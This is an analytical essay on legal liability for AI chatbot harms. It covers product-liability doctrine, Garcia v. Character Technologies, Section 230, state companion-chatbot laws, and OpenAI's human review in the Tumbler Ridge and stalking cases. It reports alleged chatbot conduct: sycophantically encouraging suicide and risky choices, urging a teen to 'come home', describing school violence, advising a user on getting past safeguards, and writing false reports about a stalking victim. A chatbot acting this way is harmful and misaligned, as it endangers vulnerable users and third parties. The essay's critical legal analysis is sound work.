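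Plaintiffs in several suits also complain that ChatGPT never ended conversations about suicide. Making it do so would be easy but might be more dangerous. Suppose that ending 10,000 such conversations would protect three people whom the chatbot would otherwise have encouraged to die, but would put five others, whom the conversation was calming, in greater danger. Ending every such conversation would then be worse than doing nothing. A chatbot that kept talking but didn't encourage suicide could protect the three without endangering the five. Anthropic made a similar judgment in August 2025, when it gave some Claude models the ability to end abusive conversations but told them not to use it when a user might be at imminent risk of harming themselves or others.

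So a family relying on this last feature would do better to propose a design between continuing the conversation indefinitely and ending it abruptly. The chatbot could stop discussing a plan, end a role-play or help the user call someone. Who else should hear about the danger is a separate question.

### Is a chatbot a product?

Strict liability applies to products but doesn't ordinarily apply to services or ideas. A chatbot has something in common with all three. National Law Review reports that OpenAI's filings in California call ChatGPT a "software-based service".

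The classic case on ideas closely resembles the trekker's. Two people relied on *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* to tell them which wild mushrooms were safe to eat, and became so ill that they needed liver transplants. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), a federal appeals court held that the book's contents were not a product and that the publisher had no duty to check them. The judges distinguished the book from aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products. They reasoned that a chart is like a compass, while the encyclopedia was like a book about how to use one. They also suggested that software might count as a product if it failed to do what its makers designed it to do.

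The trekker's chatbot resembled the encyclopedia when it told her that most people feel like this. But the encyclopedia gave every reader the same text and could not respond to a reader's symptoms. The chatbot used her symptoms and her position on the mountain to produce an answer for her to act on, which is closer to what an instrument does. The provider also controlled how the chatbot would respond to millions of people, whereas the publisher had only printed what an author wrote.

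Courts have disagreed about whether social media platforms are products. In *Jacobs v. Meta Platforms* (2023), a California judge dismissed a negligent design claim because Facebook was more like a service than a product. That year, a federal judge in California declined to classify whole platforms and instead considered whether each feature resembled a product. In October 2023, Judge Carolyn Kuhl, who oversaw the coordinated social media cases in Los Angeles, held that the platforms were not products but let the young users sue for negligence.

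If a court decides that ChatGPT is a service rather than a product, families lose strict liability and, in California, the favorable burden of proof that comes with it, but they can still argue that OpenAI designed the service carelessly. Claims over warnings may be harder to sustain than design claims. In the Los Angeles Superior Court's *Social Media Cases* (2024), Kuhl rejected a separate claim for negligent failure to warn about something other than a product, though she allowed the plaintiffs to rewrite it. Bloomberg Government's *Federal MDL Trial Tests Liability for Social Platforms* (2026) reports that verdicts in California and New Mexico in March 2026 found social media companies liable for harm to minors, so claims about the design of online services can succeed at trial.

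### Garcia v. Character Technologies

In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida issued the most influential decision on chatbots so far. Her *Order* (2025) sets out the facts as Megan Garcia alleged them, because a judge has to assume at that stage that they are true. Garcia's son, Sewell Setzer III, began using Character.AI in April 2023, when he was 14. The app store rated it suitable for ages 12 and up. He talked mostly to characters based on *Game of Thrones*, and wrote in his journal that he had fallen in love with one of them. He withdrew from his family and left his basketball team. His parents took him to a therapist, who did not know about the app and blamed social media. In February 2024, his parents took away his phone. Five days later he found it and told the character that he could come home to her right then. The chatbot asked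 him to, and moments later he killed himself.

Character Technologies, which runs the app, asked Conway to dismiss the case, but she let most of it proceed. According to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*, she ruled that the app was a product insofar as Garcia's claims arose from defects in the app rather than from "ideas or expressions within the app".

This distinction works well for some features. A missing age check, for example, is a defect in the app whatever the characters talk about. It works less well for encouragement. Sycophancy looks like part of the design because it is a general tendency that the provider trained into the model. But it reaches users only through what the chatbot writes, and a jury can't decide that a reply was too flattering without judging its content.

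Conway also let the claims against Google go ahead. Character.AI's founders had worked at Google. Garcia alleged that Google had originally built the underlying model, supplied the computing power that Character.AI needed, and knew from its own employees' research that people would read too much into such a chatbot's words. If she could prove this, Google might be liable as the maker of a defective component and for knowingly assisting Character Technologies. Google replied that it had neither made nor distributed the app. The ruling matters to any company that supplies a model for another company's chatbot, although ordinary cloud hosting would probably not be enough to support such claims, since Conway stressed that Google had tailored its services to this one customer.

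The defendants mainly argued that the US First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech, barred the whole case. As AEI's *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct* explains, they cited many cases in which courts had dismissed suits against media companies over speech that allegedly led a minor to suicide or homicide. They also argued that Character.AI's users have a right to receive what the characters write.

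Conway accepted that the company could rely on its users' rights, much as a beer seller had been allowed to rely on its customers' rights in a sex discrimination case. But she was "not prepared" to hold at that stage that the model's output was speech. The defendants had compared it to characters in video games. She replied that the Supreme Court protects video games under the First Amendment because they communicate ideas, and that the defendants had not explained why words strung together by a language model do so too.

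The free-speech organization FIRE calls Conway's analysis cursory in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, and the law professor Eric Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, thinks Conway was visibly uncomfortable with the question. They have a point about the reasoning. People read chatbots' answers for information and ideas, and a law forbidding ChatGPT to criticize the government would clearly threaten free speech, regardless of who or what wrote the sentences.

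Even if a chatbot's replies are speech, the provider could still be liable for them. Human speech is protected, but people still pay damages for fraud, defamation and bad professional advice. The radio station in *Weirum* lost even though its announcements were speech. A court could likewise hold a provider liable when its chatbot urges one identifiable person toward a danger that person has just described. It should be more careful about a rule that would make chatbots refuse to discuss suicide, because that would affect many people who are looking for help or writing a novel.

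No higher court has reviewed the ruling. Conway refused to allow an immediate appeal in July 2025, and in January 2026 Character Technologies and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families on confidential terms. Because of the settlement, no jury decided whether the app was defective or whether it caused Setzer's death. Other judges may find Conway's reasoning persuasive, but they do not have to follow it.

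### Lemmon v. Snap and Section 230

Providers may also invoke Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law that bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information somebody else provided. If a user posts a threat on Facebook, for instance, the victim can generally sue the user but not Facebook.

The leading case on its limits concerns a Snapchat feature that let users add their current speed to a photo or video. In 2017, three young men in Wisconsin died when their car ran off the road at more than 100 miles an hour. One of them had opened the feature shortly before. The parents of two of the men alleged that many users believed Snapchat would reward them for reaching 100, and that its owner, Snap, knew about this belief and about other crashes.

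A trial judge dismissed the case under Section 230, but in *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021) a federal appeals court revived it. The parents claimed that Snap had designed its product in a way that encouraged dangerous driving, not that it was liable for anything a user had published. The duty to design a reasonably safe product is separate from publishing. The following year, in *Maynard v. Snapchat*, Georgia's supreme court allowed a similar claim by a motorist hit by a driver who was allegedly using the feature. That ruling helps people like Suzanne Adams's family, since Adams took no part in her son's use of ChatGPT.

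ChatGPT's encouragement is more direct than Snapchat's, because Snap never told anyone to drive fast and its users had to guess that speeding would earn a reward. But the court in *Lemmon* decided only that Section 230 didn't bar the claim. It did not decide whether the speed feature was defective or caused the crash, and it did not discuss the First Amendment.

Another, simpler answer to Section 230 is that nobody other than the AI provider provided the information. The law's definition of a content provider includes anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the content. An AI provider could argue that its model only rearranges what it learned from other people's writing and what the user typed. This might work if the chatbot quoted a web page word for word, but it is much less plausible for a message composed for one user. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested during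 a Supreme Court hearing in 2023 that text generated by AI would fall outside the law's protection, and two of the law's original sponsors in Congress have said the same. However, the Supreme Court has not ruled on the question.

### What would a useful warning say?

A manufacturer can also be liable for failing to warn about a danger it knew or should have known about, even if the design was acceptable. Even a well-designed chainsaw is dangerous, so it comes with instructions.

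The general notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes would hardly have helped the trekker, because it appears under every answer, good or bad. A useful warning would have appeared when she described her symptoms. It would have said that the chatbot tends to agree with people and that its encouragement is not a medical opinion, and told her what to do, such as stay where she was and show the messages to someone at the lodge.

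Who needs a warning, and when, depends on the danger. Before parents let a teenager use a chatbot, they need to know that its safeguards may weaken over months of conversation. Someone who uses a chatbot every evening needs to hear about dependence before it develops. A man who already believes that his mother is spying on him may not take in a warning, or may treat it as part of the plot. In that case only a safer design would help. For much the same reason, courts generally do not let a manufacturer rely on a warning instead of removing a hazard when it could reasonably have done so.

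A family suing over a failure to warn needs to show that the user, or a parent, would have acted on an adequate warning. This seems easier to prove for a parent who says "I would never have let him use it" than for a user in despair. Courts in some states help families by presuming that people heed adequate warnings.

OpenAI's best evidence here is that ChatGPT referred Raine to sources of help more than 100 times. But a crisis referral alerts users that they may be a danger to themselves without warning them that the chatbot may also be dangerous. A user could read a hotline number and still not know that the sympathetic replies around it were unreliable.

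The referrals may also lose their effect if the chatbot then encourages what it warned against. In *Stevens v. Parke, Davis* (1973), a drug company had printed adequate warnings about a dangerous antibiotic, but its sales staff promoted the drug so vigorously that doctors prescribed it too freely. California's supreme court held that overpromotion could cancel out the warnings. A chatbot that gives a hotline number and then helps with the plan is in a similar position, except that the same chatbot gives both the warning and the encouragement, within minutes of each other.

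Whether the referrals were enough therefore depends on what ChatGPT did after making them. A few might be enough if it then declined to discuss the plan any further, but 100 might not be enough if it stopped recommending help as soon as the user objected.

### Florida v. OpenAI

On June 1, 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI over such harms. Its Attorney General's Office makes ten claims, including negligence, defective design, failure to warn, fraud, public nuisance and breaking the state's consumer protection law. It has also sued Altman personally, alleging that he overruled safety staff who wanted more time to test GPT-4o. According to the state, OpenAI moved the launch forward to beat Google by a day and squeezed months of testing into a week.

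The state uses both tests for a design defect. It argues that ordinary consumers would not expect a chatbot to volunteer suggestions about self-harm or violence, and that the dangers outweigh the benefits. It also says OpenAI never warned users that ChatGPT might do this or that teenagers might become addicted to it.

Florida's complaint says little about what a safer design would have been. It says that OpenAI could have built ChatGPT without the harmful features it alleges, and could have listened to its own scientists. The first claim only restates the accusation, and the second is about the company's conduct rather than the product's design. Florida would have a stronger case if it specified an alternative, such as the version of GPT-4o from before the April update with a limit on what it would discuss after a user mentioned suicide.

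Florida has one advantage over a bereaved family, which is that it can seek penalties without proving that ChatGPT caused anybody's death. Under its consumer protection law, a statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer, and the state can seek up to $10,000 for each willful violation. To recover damages for negligence or defective design, it would still have to prove causation. The state also asks for an order to stop OpenAI from misrepresenting ChatGPT's risks and from collecting data on children under 13 without their parents' consent.

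One of the state's examples is the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, which killed two people. In a separate suit over that attack, OpenAI answered that it had no way of knowing the gunman's plans and was not obliged to give a warning that might have stopped him, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

The parties have so far mostly argued about which court should hear the state's case. OpenAI moved it to federal court, citing its reference to a federal law on children's privacy (WQCS's *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon* (2026)). In September the federal court sent it back, because a state claim that merely refers to a federal law did not give it jurisdiction (Mealey's *Judge Sends Florida’s Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (2026)). The eight states that sued in October make many of the same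 claims, so nine state courts may answer the same questions differently, as Bernard and Hendrix point out.

### What the new statutes require

California and New York have written some of these duties into law. California's SB 243 covers "companion chatbots", which it defines as systems that give human-like answers, can meet a user's social needs and can keep up a relationship over many conversations. It exempts bots used only for purposes such as customer service. New York's law covers systems that simulate a sustained relationship by remembering the user, asking unprompted questions about feelings and discussing personal matters. ChatGPT seems to fit California's definition, but it less clearly fits New York's because it may not ask enough unprompted questions about feelings. California's AB 316 applies to AI in general. As enacted in 2025, the three laws provide the following.

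| | California SB 243 | New York's companion law | California AB 316 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force since | January 1, 2026 | November 5, 2025 | January 1, 2026 |
| Suicide and self-harm | Keep and publish a protocol for preventing such content and referring users to crisis services | Keep a protocol with reasonable efforts to detect such statements and refer users to crisis services | – |
| Saying that it is not human | Whenever a reasonable person could be misled | At the start, at most once a day, and every three hours | – |
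| Extra duties to known minors | Say that it is AI; by default, a reminder every three hours to take a break; reasonable measures against sexually explicit content | – | – |
| Who can sue | Anyone injured by a violation | The attorney general | Creates no new claim |
| Remedy | A court order; actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is more; legal fees | A court order; up to $15,000 a day | Removes a defense |

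SB 243 also requires operators to disclose that companion chatbots may not suit some minors. From July 2027, they must tell the state's Office of Suicide Prevention each year how many crisis referrals they made and what protocols they use.

Neither companion law would have helped the trekker, who never mentioned harming herself. Both also require a protocol rather than a result, so an operator with a sensible protocol may comply with SB 243 even if its chatbot fails one user badly. But the protocol must aim to prevent harmful content as well as refer users to help, so adding a hotline number to whatever the model writes would not be enough. The additional protections for minors apply only if the operator knows that the user is a minor, which gives operators some reason not to ask users their age.

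SB 243 expressly leaves other legal duties in place, so an operator that follows it can still be sued for negligence or defective design. When someone has died, such a claim will usually matter more than the statute's $1,000 per violation.

AB 316 stops companies from blaming the AI's autonomy, which rules out a defense based on Amodei's remark about how little developers understand their models. It doesn't make a family's case any easier to prove, because companies can still contest foreseeability and causation. Most of the deaths in the current suits happened before the law took effect, so courts may have to decide whether it applies to those cases.

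### The coordinated cases in California

Most of the private suits against OpenAI are now coordinated before one judge in San Francisco, under the name ChatGPT Product Liability Cases (JCCP 5431). The judge can manage the exchange of evidence and decide the legal questions the cases share. The cases remain separate, so each family still has to prove what happened to its own relative.

On February 3, 2026, the San Francisco Superior Court approved the arrangement for twelve cases. OpenAI supported it, while the Raines and the bank representing Adams's estate opposed it. The order also paused all twelve cases, including further arguments about whether the complaints were legally sufficient, until a judge was assigned to the group. This is one reason there was no early ruling on whether ChatGPT is a product.

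By late July there were about two dozen cases, and the plaintiffs' lawyers expected at least 50 (Swift, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, 2026). Microsoft is now a defendant too. In August, Judge Ethan Schulman approved a team of lawyers to lead the plaintiffs' side and warned that he would replace them if they could not work together (MLex, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*, 2026). Four more suits filed in October are likely to join these cases.

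As of early December 2026, no court in these cases is known to have decided whether ChatGPT's design was defective, whether OpenAI's warnings were adequate, or whether a defective design or inadequate warnings caused a death.

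## What does a human reviewer answer for?

A provider chooses a chatbot's design and warnings without knowing who will use it. When a human reviewer reads a flagged conversation, the provider learns that a particular user may be in danger or dangerous, and someone has to decide what to do. OpenAI made the best-known decision of this kind eight months before the Tumbler Ridge shooting.

### From the flag to the lawsuits

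OpenAI has confirmed that it flagged and banned the user in June 2025 and that she then opened a second account. O'Leary (2026), its vice president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister that human reviewers had considered referring her to the police. OpenAI decided against it because it saw no "credible and imminent planning". The company's system for catching banned users who return missed her. OpenAI told the police about the second account after her name became public.

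OpenAI began contacting the Canadian police two days after the attack of February 10, 2026, according to the US magazine Mother Jones. The following week, it publicly confirmed that it had flagged and banned the suspect's account, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026). In a letter dated February 26, O'Leary added that OpenAI had since made its referral criteria more flexible and would now report the same account.

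In April, Altman wrote to the community that he was "deeply sorry that we did not alert law enforcement". In the letter, which Tumbler RidgeLines' *OpenAI apologizes to Tumbler Ridge* (2026) prints in full, he doesn't explain who made the decision or concede that it was careless at the time. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient", according to Turki's *OpenAI apologizes for not reporting Canada mass shooter* (2026).

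The family of Maya Gebala, a 12-year-old who survived three gunshots with a catastrophic brain injury, sued first, in British Columbia in March. They alleged that OpenAI had "specific knowledge" that the user was planning a mass attack, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI sued by parents of girl critically wounded in Canada school shooting* (2026). In April, the families of seven victims, including Gebala, sued OpenAI and Altman in California, alleging that the defendants had failed to warn the police and aided the attack.

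Eby blamed OpenAI for the 30 suits filed on September 2, saying that it had walked away from mediation (The Canadian Press, 2026, *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits*). The province sued later that month (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting*). In September, OpenAI filed dozens of motions to dismiss the families' cases (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). By November there were 41 suits in California, and OpenAI argued that it had no duty to warn the police and that the First Amendment protects conversations with chatbots (McIntyre, 2026, *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*).

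### Who decided not to call the police?

Both sides agree that people at OpenAI considered calling the police. They disagree about who made the final decision and why.

The plaintiffs' account has become more specific. In March, the Gebala family alleged that about a dozen employees saw an imminent risk and suggested contacting the police, but OpenAI's leaders refused, according to Courthouse News' *Family claims OpenAI ignored warning signs ahead of Tumbler Ridge mass shooting*. Later filings mention two employees who reviewed the account and recommended a referral. In September, plaintiffs alleged that the global affairs team, led by Chris Lehane, overruled the investigators. They also alleged that Lehane or one of his subordinates made the decision and that Altman approved it, but they made these two claims "on information and belief," a phrase lawyers use for things they believe but cannot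 yet prove.

In an amended complaint from December 2026, Mark Stacey, whose wife died at the school, alleges that OpenAI rejected the recommendation twice and that concern for its reputation and valuation influenced the decision. According to EconoTimes' *Lawsuit Alleges ChatGPT Engaged With Teen’s Attack Planning Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026), OpenAI denies that its image, its valuation or a planned stock market listing played any part, and says that Altman was not involved. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, told Bond that the investigators and the legal department report to Kwon, and that Lehane had no role in the original decision.

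These denials leave open the possibility that some reviewers wanted to call the police and someone else at OpenAI decided against it. Such a disagreement would not prove carelessness, because managers who settle disputes between reviewers will sometimes overrule the one who turns out to be right. The manager's reasons for overruling a reviewer matter. A manager who took the messages for fiction at least considered the danger, unlike one who worried about headlines. If the company's threshold was unreasonable, the company could be liable even if the manager applied it honestly.

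The reviewers can answer only for what they could have read in June. According to The Canadian Press' *Parliament to address AI safety* (2026), Mother Jones reported in September that ChatGPT had vividly described violence in a classroom and advised the user on getting around its safeguards. According to Stacey's complaint, ChatGPT gave the advice about safeguards after the ban. If that is right, the advice reflects badly on ChatGPT's design and on OpenAI for failing to notice the second account, but not on the people who reviewed the first one.

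OpenAI says that ChatGPT declined more than 1,800 of the user's prompts and urged her to seek professional help in more than 500 messages. It also says more than 10,000 messages never mentioned the school or any of the plaintiffs. The last figure matters most for a reviewer, because it is harder to warn people about an attack when nobody has named a target. But the police could have visited her without knowing whom she might attack.

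Outsiders should soon be able to check some of these claims. The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports that on December 3, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ordered the release of most of the chat logs over OpenAI's objections, but withheld exchanges about weapons and explosives. Corley also noted that the user had identified herself as a minor with mental health problems. If the user said this on her first account, the reviewers had a reason for concern besides the violence.

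### What reading a conversation changes

The law generally treats a company as knowing what its employees learn in the course of their work. If a reviewer reads a threat, OpenAI can't claim ignorance just because its executives never saw it.

What a reviewer knows affects which precautions are reasonable. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Judge Learned Hand suggested that someone is careless if they fail to take a precaution that would cost less than the harm it could be expected to prevent. Suppose a mass shooting counts as a loss of $50 million, and a police referral prevents one attack in ten and costs $2,000, including the distress it causes people who turn out to be harmless. For an unknown user with a one-in-a-million chance of carrying out an attack, a referral prevents only $5 of expected harm. If a reviewer reads messages that raise the chance to one in a thousand, a referral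 prevents $5,000 of expected harm, and failing to make one begins to look careless.

But a company can know about a danger without having a duty to prevent it, since the law seldom requires anyone to help a stranger. Stacey argues that OpenAI had a psychotherapist's duty to protect people its user threatened. OpenAI replies that it had no such duty because neither it nor ChatGPT is a licensed therapist. A duty could also arise under the law of *undertakings*, by which someone who starts protecting others may have to do it with reasonable care.

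The US Supreme Court applied this idea to a lighthouse in *Indian Towing v. United States* (1955). The Coast Guard did not have to run the lighthouse, but once it did and sailors relied on the light, it had to take care to keep the light working or warn them that it had gone out.

Under the rule that California courts follow, someone who starts to help is liable only if their carelessness increased the danger, someone relied on their help, or they took over a duty that another person owed the victim. In *Williams v. State of California* (1983), part of a passing truck's brakes flew through a windshield and injured a passenger. Highway patrol officers came to investigate but did not trace the truck, so she had nobody to sue. California's supreme court held that the officers owed her no duty on the facts she had alleged, because they had not made her position worse or led her to rely on them.

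The Tumbler Ridge families face the same difficulty. Nobody at the school knew that OpenAI was reviewing the user's messages, so nobody could have taken fewer precautions because of it. The ban might have increased the danger if it drove her to an account that OpenAI wasn't watching. A source in Canadian law enforcement told Mother Jones that the ban looked like an attempt to limit corporate risk by sending her to another chatbot. But her using an unwatched account is hardly more dangerous than OpenAI never monitoring her, unless the ban also taught her to hide her intentions. The families may do better to argue that ChatGPT helped create the danger, as the radio station's contest did in *Weirum*, because they would then not need to show that anyone relied on the reviewers.

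A parent who has linked their account to a teenager's would have a much stronger claim based on an undertaking. The parent may check on the teenager less often because they know OpenAI may notify them if the teenager seems to be in acute distress. If a reviewer then carelessly dismisses an obvious emergency, the parent can point to the checks they skipped because they trusted OpenAI.

### Would liability reward companies for not looking?

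If reading a conversation can make a provider liable, the provider may have a reason not to read any. Suppose a chatbot would contribute to ten serious incidents a year without human review, and review would prevent six of them. If the provider is liable only when someone has read the conversation, it faces up to four claims with review and none without. Abolishing the review team would then save the provider money but lead to six more incidents a year.

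Reviewing content has exposed internet companies to liability before. In 1991, a federal court declined to hold the online service CompuServe liable for a defamatory publication it had not reviewed. In 1995, a New York court held that its competitor Prodigy could be liable for a user's post, partly because Prodigy moderated its message boards. Congress passed Section 230 the following year, partly so that companies would not be punished for moderating.

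The incentive changes if a provider is also liable for dangers it should have discovered. In the example, it would then face up to four claims with review and ten without. It would have a defense in some of the four, because a reviewer can be wrong without being careless. The worry is therefore a good argument against basing liability on actual knowledge alone, but a weaker one against requiring reasonable care in looking for danger.

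A duty to monitor conversations also has drawbacks. Courts would have to decide how much monitoring is reasonable, and a company afraid of lawsuits might read far more private conversations than it needs to. Michael German, a former FBI agent and civil liberties advocate, told Mother Jones that such monitoring produces many false alarms. He still thinks AI companies should be liable if their products encourage harm.

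Some conversations already go largely unmonitored. More than 9 million people use ChatGPT through their employers, whose contracts generally restrict the provider's access to the data. An AI industry source told Mother Jones that this is often "just a total blind spot". This seems to be because business customers want privacy, not because providers fear liability. Providers also have commercial reasons to read conversations from ordinary accounts. According to Cox, the prompts that people read to improve OpenAI's models can include sensitive personal information. A company that allows this can hardly argue that reading conversations for signs of danger would be too intrusive.

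### When is it fair to blame the reviewer?

Reviewers deserve blame for a bad decision only if they had a fair chance of making a good one, which requires enough information and time, suitable training and the authority to act.

In the Tumbler Ridge case, a reviewer would not have known important facts about the user unless she mentioned them. She had a history of involuntary hospitalization. Police had gone to her home in 2023 after she started a fire, and had once taken guns from the home and later returned them. (She did not use those guns in the attack.) The police knew some of this history but not what she had told ChatGPT. Threat assessment teams exist partly to combine such information. The missing information makes it easier to excuse a reviewer who misjudged the threat, but it is also a reason to pass on a worrying case, since the police might know something that makes it much more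 serious.

Reviewers probably have little time for each conversation. Pulitzer Center describes a tiny group reading through millions of messages. OpenAI estimates that about 1.2 million users a week show signs of suicidal planning. Spending five minutes on each would take 100,000 hours, or the full working week of 2,500 reviewers. OpenAI can rank the conversations automatically and send only the worst to people. But if it hires too few reviewers even for those, the resulting mistakes are largely the company's fault.

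We know little about how accurate these reviewers are, because no AI company is known to publish error rates for them. Facebook's review teams are a rough comparison. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote in 2018 that they made the wrong call in more than one in ten cases. In those cases they had misapplied Facebook's own rules. A reviewer judging a threat has the harder task of predicting what someone will do. A 2017 meta-analysis of 365 studies by Joseph Franklin and colleagues found that individual risk factors predicted suicidal thoughts and behavior only slightly better than chance.

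Training seems to make reviewers more consistent. In a 2018 study, Han-Chin Shing and colleagues asked experts in suicide prevention and untrained online workers to judge people's risk of suicide from their Reddit posts. On a scale where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement, the experts scored about 0.81 and the online workers about 0.55. People can agree and all be wrong, but when two reviewers would often reach opposite decisions about the same user, it seems harsh to blame one of them for getting it wrong.

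OpenAI trains its reviewers on its policies, and mental health and behavioral experts now help with difficult cases. O'Leary wrote that the company brought in such experts "several months" before February 2026 to refine its criteria, so the June 2025 reviewers may not have had their help. The new criteria also allow for a dangerous user who does not discuss the target, means and timing of an attack. If OpenAI would now refer the same account, at least part of the problem lay in the rules rather than in how the reviewers read the messages. OpenAI could reply that it wrote the new rules with hindsight.

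*Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* (Osman, 2026) reports that Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, asked OpenAI in March to re-examine every message it had flagged in the previous year. This could also be a way to measure how reliable the reviewers are. New reviewers could judge a sample of old cases without seeing the original decisions, once under the old rules and once under the new ones. If their decisions under the old rules differed from the original ones, that would point to inconsistent reviewers. The difference between their decisions under the old and new rules would show how much the rules mattered.

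The work can also harm reviewers. In 2020, Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle claims by moderators who said that reading and watching disturbing material had damaged their mental health. Kwon told Bond that OpenAI's staff know they may make a decision they will think about for the rest of their lives. A provider that leaves reviewers exhausted and unsupported fails them and makes mistakes more likely.

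### The employer's liability and the overruled reviewer

Families rarely have a reason to sue a reviewer personally. An employer is liable for its employees' carelessness at work (*vicarious liability*) and has far more money. California also requires employers to cover losses that employees suffer as a direct result of doing their jobs. Nearly everyone who reviewed the Tumbler Ridge user's account worked in California, according to the plaintiffs' filings.

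Vicarious liability requires that somebody at the company was careless. If the trekker's reviewer reasonably followed instructions to close any file that didn't involve violence or self-harm, the reviewer may have done nothing wrong. The provider can still be *directly* liable for writing those instructions, hiring too few reviewers or training them badly. Direct liability also matters if the reviewers work for an outside contractor, because a company is often not liable for a contractor's carelessness but remains answerable for its own rules and its managers' decisions.

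A reviewer who recommends calling the police and is overruled has usually done what the job required. The recommendation also weakens the company's position, because it shows that someone there recognized the danger. Companies may therefore be tempted to discourage staff from writing down such warnings. A threat assessment leader told Mother Jones that companies talk themselves out of reporting for fear of being wrong, but by then they have documented their concern.

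Whether an overruled reviewer should do more is similar to a question hospitals face when a nurse thinks a doctor is ignoring an emergency. In *Darling v. Charleston Community Memorial Hospital* (1965), an 18-year-old lost his leg after a doctor set it badly in plaster. The Illinois Supreme Court held that a jury could find that the nurses should have recognized the danger, told the doctor and, if he did nothing, gone to the hospital's authorities. The hospital was liable for their failure.

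By the same reasoning, an OpenAI reviewer who still believes lives are in danger should take the case above the manager who rejected it. Going directly to the police would be a much bigger step, because it would break confidentiality rules, might get the reviewer fired, and might expose a harmless user to armed officers. If the reviewer is nearly certain that someone is about to kill, saving lives matters more than any of this. But in June 2025 the reviewers were judging an uncertain risk, so it is hard to say that they had to defy their employer.

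A provider could make such defiance less necessary by letting a senior safety officer approve a referral over everyone else's objections, and by recording its reasons whenever it rejects a referral. Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, wants authority outside the companies. He told Bond that the only people looking at the safety systems are those who make money from them.

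### Are reviewers a moral crumple zone?

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that when an automated system fails, the people nearest to it can take the blame even though they had little control over what happened. This protects the technology and the company behind it, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash.

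One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Many people blamed the operators, who had not realized that a valve was stuck open. But a light on their panel had misled them, because it showed only whether the system had sent the valve a signal to close.

It is sometimes fair to blame the person nearest to an accident. In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while its safety driver was looking at a phone. The driver, who later pleaded guilty to endangerment, deserved some of the blame. Uber, which disabled the car's built-in emergency braking whenever its own system was driving, also deserved some of the blame but faced no criminal charges.

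Reviewers have even less control than these operators, because they can't change what the chatbot tells the user. They see a conversation only after a filter has picked it out, and can act only through the options the company gives them. They are usually reading what the chatbot has already said, so calling them a "human in the loop" wrongly suggests that they supervise it.

Still, Elish's idea does not fit the public argument about Tumbler Ridge well, because the plaintiffs blame Altman, Lehane and the company, and present the reviewers as people who tried to prevent the attack. It fits the trekker's reviewer much better. If the trekker's family learned that a reviewer had read her last messages and closed the file, the provider could fire that reviewer and say it had dealt with the problem, while keeping both the review instructions and the model that encouraged her to climb.

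Providers can also rely less on reviewers. According to Rijo, OpenAI plans to stop giving teenagers practical details about weapons, even if they show no violent intent, and ChatGPT will be able to end chats fixated on violence. These safeguards work during the conversation, before anyone has had time to review it.

### A stalking victim's warning

In April 2026, a woman using the name Jane Doe sued OpenAI over her former boyfriend's use of ChatGPT. According to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026), she alleges that ChatGPT fueled his delusions about her, encouraged him to send her death threats, and wrote false clinical reports portraying her as dangerous, which he sent to her family, friends and colleagues.

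According to her complaint, OpenAI's filters flagged his account in August 2025 under the category "Mass Casualty Weapons" and deactivated it. The next day, a human reviewer decided this had been a mistake, although the chats named people he was targeting. She also says OpenAI took no action after she sent it a notice of abuse. By January 2026 he was in custody, facing four felony counts involving bomb threats and assault with a deadly weapon. A court found him unfit to stand trial, and she says he was later released because of a procedural failure by the state.

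OpenAI says it suspended the account on April 8, when it first learned of the situation. She sued the next day. On April 13, Judge Harold Kahn ordered OpenAI to keep the account blocked until a further hearing on May 6 and to give her lawyers the chat logs. Because this was an emergency order to prevent harm, he did not decide whether OpenAI had been careless or which side was right about the earlier notice.

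If her account is accurate, the August reviewer did more than fail to help, because they gave a dangerous user his access back. In the Tumbler Ridge case, OpenAI left the ban in place. OpenAI could argue that the reviewer only restored the access he had before the filter acted. But lending a car to someone you know is drunk can make you liable for the crash, even if that person drove your car yesterday. Much would depend on what the reviewer saw and how clearly it suggested danger. The reviewer may also have had good reason to suspect a false alarm, since the filter's label mentioned weapons capable of mass casualties rather than stalking. Elish's warning applies here, because it would be easy to blame one employee for a decision that OpenAI may have given them little time or guidance to make.

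The woman's notice would have added information that a reviewer couldn't get by rereading the chats. A reviewer who sees a man describe his former girlfriend as a threat can't tell whether she exists, whether he has contacted her, or whether he is writing fiction. The woman can answer all of these questions and may have police reports or copies of his messages. Once she writes, OpenAI also knows exactly who is in danger. If it tells her it is dealing with the problem, she may rely on that and put off other steps to protect herself, which would strengthen a claim based on an undertaking.

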